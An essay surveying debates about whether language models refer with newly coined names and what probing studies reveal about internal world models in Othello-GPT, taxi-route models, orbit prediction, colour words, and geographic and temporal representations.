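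GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century and wrote a famous pamphlet criticizing the French monarchy. Starlight became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This sounds like Robespierre. If the name refers to him, it can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses, assuming that nobody in the training text called him Marion Starlight.

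Lederman and Mahowald also describe a case in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and uses the names to describe it. Unlike Robespierre, who was in the training text under his own name, the parts of the picture didn't exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this but didn't report a trial. Current models can do it easily.

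Their argument that such cases are evidence of intentions in the model goes roughly like this:

1. The new name refers to something.
2. It doesn't inherit its reference from earlier uses of the name.
3. On standard theories such as Kripke's, introducing a name requires someone to intend to refer to a thing with it.
4. No human being has an intention that could do this for the new name.
5. So the model probably has one.

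To support premise 4, Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might explain why the name refers. One group gives human feedback during fine-tuning, but they expect that models without such feedback could perform the task well enough. Another group is the developers, who might intend the output to be meaningful in general. But two teams could build the same model, one because it wanted a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. Lederman and Mahowald find it odd to suppose that the name would refer only in the chatbot's output.

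They think readers are the most promising group. Cappelen and Dever prefer whichever referent gives interpreters the most knowledge, which would favor Robespierre, since readers can learn about him from the text. In reply, Lederman and Mahowald describe a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, making a sound just like the English word "rain". People could learn about the weather from the frog, but its croak wouldn't be the English word. This is a good objection to a theory that considers only what readers can learn, but it doesn't rule out one that also requires the rest of the text to consist of words with the right history.

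Users are the remaining group, and the objection to relying on their intentions turns out to be weaker.

### From new names to beliefs and intentions

If a model can have intentions, they would explain how the new names it introduces can refer to things. Lederman and Mahowald connect the possibility of such intentions with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in many different circumstances that people can work out without too much trouble.

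Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, because we have no independent way of telling when an apple wants to fall. Physics could in principle also predict when a friend will buy coffee, but the calculation would be hopeless, and it is much easier to rely on what the friend wants and believes. Interpretationists conclude that the friend really has these beliefs and desires. This doesn't mean that a system has beliefs whenever somebody thinks it does. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, impressed some users, but describing it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better than attributing beliefs to it does.

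If someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for some facts about Lu, the model may answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The numbers inside the model fully explain this answer, but nobody could use them to predict it by hand. The answer is easy to predict if we assume the model believes that Lu is a history professor. Lederman and Mahowald say that interpretationists may therefore credit models with beliefs, as long as the models' answers don't become too inconsistent. They stress that this wouldn't make the models conscious or especially intelligent, since many philosophers think that even spiders and fish have beliefs.

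Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that novel reference is "some evidence" that models have beliefs, desires and intentions as interpretationists understand them. In the earlier draft, they argued that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that models have these states. The increase could be small. Suppose someone gives interpretationism a 20 percent chance of being true. Suppose also that novel reference raises the probability that models have intentions from 50 to 70 percent if interpretationism is true, and makes no difference if it is false. The overall probability then rises by 0.2 × 0.2, or four percentage points.

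It is also unclear how much new names add for interpretationists themselves. They look at the whole pattern of a model's behavior, and the example of Lu involves no new reference. Whether "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre makes no difference to how the model behaves. People who reject interpretationism would have to rely on the disputed claim that naming requires an intention.

The evidence that GPT-4 had Robespierre in mind is also incomplete. Most of the description fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, a younger member of the Committee of Public Safety who was guillotined with Robespierre. Researchers could give the model the same text many times and ask it who Starlight was. If it always answered "Robespierre", that would support the claim that it had settled on him. If it sometimes answered "Saint-Just", it would be hard to argue that it had meant one of them all along.

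If models do have intentions, that affects more than made-up names. A model would then be an agent in Lederman and Mahowald's sense, and its "Peano" could refer in the same way as Luke's. The account of derivative reference would matter mainly for systems without intentions.

### New names without an intention in the model

The description of Marion Starlight might be enough to give the name a referent. Terms such as "Committee of Public Safety" can inherit their reference from the training text, and the new name could then refer to whoever best fits the description, as "Jack the Ripper" did. On the descriptivist view in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a made-up name needs no special explanation. The Gödel case counts against that view for established names, but a newly introduced name has no earlier referent for the description to conflict with.

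However, a description doesn't always give a name a referent. A novel could use the same sentences about an invented revolutionary called Marion Starlight, and the name would refer to nobody, even if the character's life closely matched Robespierre's. So something besides the sentences themselves has to make GPT-4's text a description of a real person, and the obvious candidate is the user's request for one.

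Lederman and Mahowald reply that the user can't be essential. If a single-word model happened to produce the same prompt by chance, and GPT-4 gave the same answer, they think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although no user had asked for anything. But on their own account, the random prompt would mean nothing, so it wouldn't be a request to describe a real person, and it is much less clear why the answer should count as biography and not fiction. Their example doesn't seem strong enough to rule out an explanation that relies on both the description and the user's request.

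The new name might also get its reference by replacing an old one. Suppose a program for anonymizing medical records changes "Jane Smith" to "Patient 17" everywhere. "Patient 17" now refers to Jane Smith, even though nobody has used the label for her before and the program has no intentions. Similarly, if the internal state that normally leads a model to output "Robespierre" also produced the text about Marion Starlight, "Marion Starlight" could refer to Robespierre. The user's instructions would then play the same role as the purpose of the anonymizing program's designers. This explanation doesn't work for the parts of a new picture, because they had no earlier names to replace.

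Stone and Stojnić reply to both of Lederman and Mahowald's examples. They think the circumstances in which someone introduces a name, together with the conventions of conversation, determine what it refers to. They imagine a friend who plays the Marion Starlight game while thinking of Paul Barras, a politician who helped overthrow Robespierre. The friend misremembers the history and gives a description that fits Robespierre. According to Stone and Stojnić, the text is about Robespierre, even though the friend was thinking of Barras.

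This isn't obvious. If the friend then announced that the answer was Barras, the other players would probably complain that Barras wasn't executed. They would be treating the text as a false description of Barras, not as a true description of Robespierre. Under the rules, the friend had to pick a person before describing them, so that choice may well have settled whom the name referred to.

Their example about a picture is more convincing. A friend draws a rooster and a frog and says, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant to give the names the other way round. It is natural to say that Ted is now the rooster. The friend assigned the names using "rooster" and "croaker", which already had meanings that didn't depend on what the friend had in mind. A model that labels a picture it has drawn can use the same kind of sentence, with words from its training text.

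But the friend does intend to name the animals, and only mixes up which name goes with which. So the example shows that a speaker's words can determine what a name refers to even when the speaker intended something else, but not that a system with no intentions could introduce a name. Stone and Stojnić would answer that naming is a conventional move, which a model can make by producing the right sentence in the right place, much as a chess program makes moves without intending to follow the rules of chess.

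Bibliotechnists can also deny that made-up names refer and still accept the rest of Lederman and Mahowald's account. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this option. Bibliotechnists who take it would have to say that "Marion Starlight" only seems to refer to Robespierre.

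## What probes find in models trained on game moves

Several of the arguments about reference and understanding, including Titus's, depend on what happens inside a language model. This is hard to study in a chatbot, because nobody can list everything its training text describes. Some researchers have therefore trained small language models on records of board games. They can calculate the exact position after every move and check whether anything in the model corresponds to it.

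### How a probe works

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers feed the model many inputs for which they know some fact, such as whether a certain square is empty, and record the activations. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the fact from the activations alone, and test it on new inputs. If it does well, the activations carry information about the fact.

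A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network. It can find information encoded in more complicated forms, but it can also compute more of the answer itself, so a good score may be due as much to the probe as to the model.

Researchers often compare a probe's score with a baseline, which they get by running the same procedure on a network of the same design whose weights are still random. This network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input, so a probe can usually extract some information from them. The difference between the two scores measures what the model learned in training better than either score alone.

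Even a large difference doesn't show that the model uses the information, just as a tree doesn't use the information in its rings. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, let the model continue its calculation, and check whether its output changes as expected if it relied on that information.

### Learning Othello from transcripts

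In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the center. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly give each disc's current color.

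Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Each game was a sequence of up to 60 tokens, each standing for the square where a player placed a disc. The tokens were arbitrary labels, and nothing in the model's design indicated that C4 is next to B4, or that there were rules, players or a board. The model had eight layers, each producing 512 numbers for every move in the sequence. Its only training task was to predict the next move.

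One version of the model was trained on about 112,000 championship games, and another on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. On new games, the championship version's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent for the random-game version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

Memorizing games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another version on random games after choosing one of the four possible opening moves and removing every game that began with it, about a quarter of all possible games. The model's error rate on games with that opening was only 0.02 percent.

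They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time. These are the lowest error rates that the probes reached in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

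The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the random one. The nonlinear probes did far better on the trained networks than on the random one, where they barely beat the linear probes. The nonlinear probes were therefore unlikely to be working out the board by themselves, since they would then have done well on the random network too.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues next changed the color of a single disc in the model's activations. If *x* is the list of activations and *B′* is the altered board, they repeatedly replaced *x* with

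*x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B′*)/∂*x*,

where *p*(*x*) is the probe's reading, *L* measures how far that reading is from *B′*, and α sets the size of each step. In plain terms, they adjusted the activations until the probe read the disc as having the other color. A single edit was not enough, because the next layer drew on information from earlier moves and partly undid it. They therefore edited a middle layer and every layer after it.

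Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal. If the altered board had, say, nine legal moves, Li and colleagues took the model's nine most probable moves and counted the missing legal moves and the included illegal ones. Relative to the altered board, the model made an average of 2.68 such errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

The study also included boards that no legal game could reach. Errors on these boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06, and the model responded to the altered disc as the rules of Othello require. This is the study's most impressive result, because the model can't have seen a game that passed through such a position.

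Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time to measure how much each square contributed to a prediction. In the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost exactly the ones that made the predicted move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about which moves good players choose.

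### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes depended on which labels they were trained to predict. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were up to 99.6 percent accurate, while the linear probes they trained to classify discs as black or white were at most 75 percent accurate.

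Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two codings. But a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and a weighted sum can't express that combination. The relative coding also suits the model's task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's.

Coding each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" made editing the board much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's vector for one of these states to the activations at each layer. Average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's color, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) used linear probes to edit the position inside a chess-playing model. They succeeded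 in 88 percent of cases by a measure based on the probability of legal moves.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. This became more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the model may be able to use a shortcut instead of working out the whole board first. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, so the model seems to use the board and the shortcuts together.

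### Re-examinations in 2025 and 2026

These were early results about one small model, and later researchers have asked how much the probe scores really show. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a score with a "floor", the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input without using the model at all. For Othello, the description recorded which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignored all later changes of color. That was enough to get about 80 percent of squares right. The ceiling is 100 percent, because the moves completely determine the board. The share of the available improvement that a probe achieves is then

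(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A linear probe for black and white scored about 74 percent, which is below the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model keeps track of flipped discs. Garg's nonlinear probe scored 89 percent, achieving 45 percent of the possible improvement over the floor. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6 percent against a floor of about 81 percent, achieving 92 percent of the possible improvement. The best evidence that the model encodes the board is therefore still well above the floor.

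Another worry is that a model can encode the board without fully following the rules. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT gave to all illegal moves. The total was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1 percent by move 58, even though the most probable move is almost always legal. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves, and could also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: those onto occupied squares, those that trap nothing, and those that would be legal only for the other player. Cao and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses this information.

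In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including the much larger Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, all of them predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time, but after training on only 2,000 games, between a third and three-quarters of their predictions were illegal. Earlier training on ordinary language often made their predictions worse. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, their error rates were roughly 3 to 6 percent even after the full training.

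Yuan and Søgaard then tried to match the activations of one model to those of another without specifying which positions corresponded. The similarity after matching ranged from 73 to 97 percent. They regard this as a counterexample to the claims of Bender and Koller and of Harnad about what a system can learn from symbols alone. The result is good evidence that different models learn much the same structure, but the scores compare models with each other rather than with a board, and all the models learned from the same kind of transcripts. As in Søgaard's radio example, symbols can't be matched to something else without access to that thing.

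Other recent work studies how the model organizes the board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, point out that separate probes for each square do not account for squares and colors being distinct concepts, and they look for structure that the probes share. *MetaOthello* (2026) examines models that learned games with different rules, and uses the probe for one game to edit the board in another to test whether representations that look alike also serve the same function.

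### A bag of local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account that the model updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. This account doesn't explain how the model does either. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, suggest that the model relies on many rules about small parts of the board rather than one compact procedure.

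One of the rules the model learned is roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be the opponent's. This rule is often right, and when it is wrong, the model usually reaches the correct answer a few layers later, as other rules outweigh it. Some neurons (single units of the network) respond mainly to the number of moves played so far, which helps the model predict legal moves because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game.

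For about 75 percent of the 1,036 patterns of discs that can make some move legal, Lin and colleagues found a neuron in the middle layers that detected a group of patterns for a single move almost perfectly. When they switched off such neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5 percent on average. Switching off such neurons in the last layer raised it by 15 percent, so those neurons seem to lower probabilities that earlier layers have set too high.

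Readers of the post replied that any fast parallel calculation might look like this. An electronic circuit that adds two numbers in a few steps also consists of many simple local operations, but it still adds. Othello-GPT has only eight layers to work out the effects of up to 60 moves, so it can't replay the game one move at a time as a person would. Lin and colleagues say that they can't rule out a compact procedure alongside the rules.

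The reply seems right but incomplete. If many local rules produce a state that almost always matches the board, and editing that state changes the predicted moves correctly, then the model tracks the board. Its reliance on local rules still affects how far this ability extends, because rules that are usually right can fail in unfamiliar situations where a general procedure would not.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

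Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that a high rate of legal moves can be misleading. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

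Their main experiment used the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They represented the streets as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. They then turned routes between the points into sequences, each giving the origin, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast". They trained one model on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if traffic slowed some streets, and a third on random walks through the city.

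All three models did very well by the usual standards. Nearly 100 percent of their predicted turns were possible, and the shortest-route model produced the shortest route 97 percent of the time. Linear probes could read the current intersection from the activations at least 91 percent of the time.

The new tests use longer continuations. Two sequences lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. A taxi's state, for example, is its current intersection and its destination, whatever route it took.

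Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model merges states correctly by giving it two different routes to the same intersection with the same destination. They sampled 30 continuations that the model accepted after one route and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. To test whether it separates states, they took two different states, found continuations that were legal from only one, and checked whether the model treated them differently. They also added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one that left the destination reachable.

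| Training routes | Intersection read by probe | Merging states | Separating states | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The test for merging is strict, because a model fails on a pair of routes if it gives even one turn in any of the 30 continuations a probability below 1 percent. When Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead, the random-walk model passed every time. But the detours show that the strictness of the test doesn't fully explain the failures. When one turn in a hundred went wrong, the shortest-route model failed on almost a third of its trips, whereas a driver with an accurate map would hardly be affected.

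Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional slips alone don't explain the model's errors.

The same tests gave very different results for the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games merged boards correctly 98 percent of the time and separated them almost perfectly, and nearly all its games stayed legal despite detours. The championship version merged almost none of the boards, and when Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 percent of its moves with other legal moves, only about 5 percent of its games stayed legal. The strongest evidence for an encoded board therefore comes from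 a model that also passes these stricter tests. A reader who saw only the probe results might have thought the championship model had learned much the same thing less accurately.

### Orbits without gravity

A model might encode a state accurately enough for the task it was trained on but not use it for other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained models new tasks. They simulated planets moving around stars under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of network most language models use, on 10 million sequences of positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

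They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the strength of the force is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor. When a program searched for the formula that best fitted them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the supposed force depended only on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), so the distance to the star made no difference. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

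This is convincing evidence that the transformer had not organized its predictions around Newton's law. The result is less surprising than it may sound, since Kepler predicted orbits very accurately from their shapes without any theory of gravity, and nothing in the model's training rewarded it for more than accurate predictions. Machine learning can find the law, and Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier project that recovered it from orbits with a network whose designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed and how a network's built-in tendencies affect what it learns.

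In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also trained several kinds of network to predict Othello moves, then gave them small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. The networks often gave different answers for identical boards, and similar answers for different boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It had recovered "enough of" the board to predict moves.

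This result is consistent with the editing experiments. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues studied what a model uses to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues studied what it relies on when learning something new. A model could use an encoded board to predict moves without relying on it to learn a new task.

### Why a game record isn't ordinary text

The Othello experiments show that a network trained only on sequences can learn to track something that is not explicit in them. This is strong evidence against the idea that predicting text can only teach a network which tokens tend to follow which. The taxi and orbit experiments show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee this kind of learning, and that a network may learn only as much structure as its task requires.

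The variety of the training data also seems to affect what a network learns. In both Othello and Manhattan, the model trained on random games or routes learned a far more coherent structure than the models trained on purposeful ones. It was also trained on much more data, which could be part of the explanation. But the model trained on routes with traffic had about ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model and did no better, so quantity alone probably isn't enough. People also write with purposes and leave most possible sentences unwritten, though a large language model's training text is vastly more varied than a collection of shortest routes.

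Othello transcripts are an unusually favorable case in other ways. Every transcript is complete, and every move in it is legal. Each token always stands for the same square, and no square has two tokens. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the whole board from the moves. Ordinary text leaves out most of what its writers know, contains mistakes and lies, and often uses one word for several things or several words for one thing. It also describes things that don't depend on it, whereas the moves in an Othello transcript determine the position on the board.

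Even in Othello, the transcripts don't connect the tokens to a physical board. People supply the convention that assigns each token to a square. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) lists this convention among the "bridge principles" that relate the model to the game. So even if a model encodes a board, it is a further question whether that encoding is about an actual board. The same transcripts would fit any 64 things that stood in the right relations, much as Newman's spoons fitted the pattern of the three towns.

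Researchers can calculate the correct answers for a game probe from the same sequence of moves that the model received. They can't calculate the location of Paris from the letters in its name, so a probe for places needs answers from another source, such as an atlas.

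## What probes find about places, times and colours in language models

Researchers check whether a model's activations for places match an atlas, and whether its activations for colours match data on how colours look to people. Neither structure was part of the model's input. A match is harder to interpret than in the Othello experiments, because ordinary text states many facts about places and colours outright and people tend to mention nearby places together.

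### Colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues used 330 colour samples, each named by 51 people. They located the samples in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They then took representations of the colour words from three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. In one version of the test, they put every colour word into the same 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is red", so that differences in context couldn't affect the result.

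Their first test used the 18 most common colour words. For each word, they ranked the others by similarity to it, once in the model and once in CIELAB. They then scored how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for unrelated rankings. With the identical sentences, BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which is better than chance, but fastText, a much simpler program that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23.

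In the second test, a linear probe predicted a sample's CIELAB coordinates from the words people had used for it. With a probe's score on shuffled coordinates subtracted, BERT's best layer explained 76 percent of the variation and ELECTRA's 78 percent, compared with 72 percent for fastText and 70 to 72 percent for plain counts of neighbouring words. Text clearly contains information about which colours look alike, but simple word statistics already captured most of what these models encoded.

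People who have been blind from birth also learn colour words without seeing colours. In *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), the psychologists Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars. They also explained this in similar ways and made similar inferences about invented objects. The blind participants seem to have learned more from conversation about why things have the colours they do than about the colour of each thing.

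A speaker can refer to colours without having seen any, as blind people do when they use the word "red". But blind people can touch coloured objects such as bananas and talk to people who see them, while a text-only model can do neither during pretraining.

### Directions on a grid

A model might encode how direction words relate to each other without being able to apply them to anything. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a few examples could teach GPT-3 and several sizes of GPT-2 to apply them. Each example was a small grid of 0s with a single 1, labelled with the 1's position, such as "northeast". The examples covered only some of the directions, so a model might see north and east and then have to label a 1 in the south. For colours, the models had to name the colour specified by an RGB code, which gives the amounts of red,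 green and blue.

The web has many tables that match RGB codes to colour names, so a model could succeed from memory. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated the worlds. A person who knows how the directions relate and is told that east is north will infer that west is south. Likewise, a model that relies on such relations should do as well in a rotated world as in the original, but badly if the labels are random.

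| First answer correct, untaught words | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-3, colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Largest GPT-2, directions | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Largest GPT-2, colours | 10% | 9% | 6% |

Guessing among the eight directions would be right about 13 percent of the time, so only GPT-3 learned the task. When Patel and Pavlick accepted any of three answers, GPT-3 got 60 percent of the directions right in the original worlds and 61 percent in the rotated ones. The rotated worlds are a good control, and memorized tables can't explain these results.

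Coelho Mollo and Millière think the colour results suggest that GPT-3's colour words may have nearly the same geometry as RGB space. That is a generous reading of 23 percent accuracy, especially since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". Patel and Pavlick also had to give GPT-3 correctly labelled examples. Their experiment therefore shows that GPT-3 needed little help to connect direction words to a grid, but not that it had connected them to anything before it got that help.

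### Cities and dates

Early results on geography were modest. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The predictions were off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometers on average, which is often close enough to get the continent right but not much more. Other probes predicted whether two countries share a border and were right 81 to 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Word2Vec, a much simpler model, did about as well on both tasks.

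Larger models did much better. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people, artworks and news stories through Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name. These are the results for the largest model on names that the probes had not seen, where an *R*² of 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

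| What the probe predicted | Names in the data | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.86 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 |
| Death years of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.84 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 |
| Dates of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 |

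Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, so the linear probes probably missed little. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that these models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

They also pointed out that the probe itself could be supplying the map. If the model only encodes which country each place is in, the probe could learn a latitude and longitude for each country during training, and then put each place near the middle of the right country.

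Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model encodes more than country labels by removing one country at a time from the probe's training data. They scored each prediction by the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, so lower is better and random predictions would score 0.5. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from its neighbors but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model encodes more than country labels, and they admit that labels for larger regions could produce the same result.

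Another difficulty is that Llama-2's training text may have stated the answers outright. The places in the worldwide data all have Wikipedia articles, which often give coordinates, just as biographies give years of death. A person can also learn where Reykjavik is from an encyclopedia, so a model that memorized the city's coordinates would still have information about Reykjavik. But if Llama-2 did memorize the coordinates, the probe results don't show that it worked out the map from indirect clues.

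### How much comes from knowing the country

In 2026, the best check on these results came from a comparison with much simpler representations. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the tests on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures with fixed word vectors. One version averaged the vectors of the words in each name. Another used a single vector for each Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. Neither involves a network that processes the name in context. These are the results for places that have such an article vector:

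| Representation | *R*² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

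The third column measures how well the probe orders places in the same country from south to north and from west to east. The probe did this poorly for all the representations. A high *R*² doesn't show that a probe can do this, because guessing the average position of each place's country would give an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For death years, knowing only the century gives an *R*² of almost exactly 1.

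Simple associations between words can help identify a place's country or region. Names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while names of places further west are closer to American universities. Barenholtz concludes that accurate probes can't by themselves distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words, but doesn't claim that language models lack world models.

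This is a convincing correction to the usual reading of Gurnee and Tegmark's figures, but it may understate what the language models encode. The article vectors match Pythia's *R*², but their median error is about twice as large. They also have an advantage because each vector is already matched to the right place, while a language model has to work out which place a name refers to.

Barenholtz took Llama-2's activations, removed everything that could be linearly predicted from a place's country, and trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe's correlations within countries were 0.55 and 0.53, well above those of the original probe, so the activations contain information about where a place is within its country. The worldwide probe probably makes little use of this information because its score depends much more on getting the country right. Gurnee and Tegmark's result for the United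 States also supports this, since country labels can't explain it, although state labels might.

Barenholtz also trained probes on four continents and tested them on a fifth. The probes' predictions were worse than guessing the average position, whichever representation they used. If Llama-2 encoded the whole world on one flat map, a probe trained on four continents should also have worked on the fifth.

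Untrained networks are a useful baseline here, as they were for Othello. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a probe on a model of Manhattan's streets recovered the coordinates of intersections with an *R*² of 0.99. The same probe on a network with random weights got 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude, so a score of about 0.5 in this setting would not be evidence of what the model had learned.

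### Why word counts contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why probes for places and times work so well. They start from how often two words *i* and *j* occur near each other, compared with what one would expect by chance:

*M*(*i*, *j*) = log [*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*))].

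Programs like Word2Vec choose vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors is close to *M*, a measure of how much more often the words occur together than they would by chance. Karkada and colleagues found that for the names of months, *M* depends almost entirely on how many months apart the two are. It is about the same for March and April as for September and October.

If *M* depends only on the gap, each row of the 12 × 12 table of months is the row above it shifted by one place. The main patterns in any table like this are waves. The strongest pair of waves gives month number *t* two coordinates proportional to

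cos(2π*t*/12) and sin(2π*t*/12),

which puts the twelve months at equal distances around a circle. Researchers had already found such circles inside language models. Years and places don't wrap around in this way, so their vectors form open curves and curved sheets. The slowest wave rises from one end to the other, which lets a linear probe read off a rough date or position, and faster waves add precision. For the 48 contiguous American states, a calculation that used only the distances between them predicted patterns much like those in a real language model.

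Karkada and colleagues deleted all the information about which months occur together from statistics for English Wikipedia, and the resulting vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order. They left out May because "may" is also a verb. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and enough of these words can restore the order of the months. A model could therefore encode that two cities are close together even if no text mentioned both.

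These results support Barenholtz's point that a probe can succeed even if the model does no elaborate calculation. They also suggest that Gurnee and Tegmark drew too sharp a contrast between "superficial statistics" and representations of the real world. People mention nearby towns together because the towns share roads, weather and governments, so the word counts contain information about distance.

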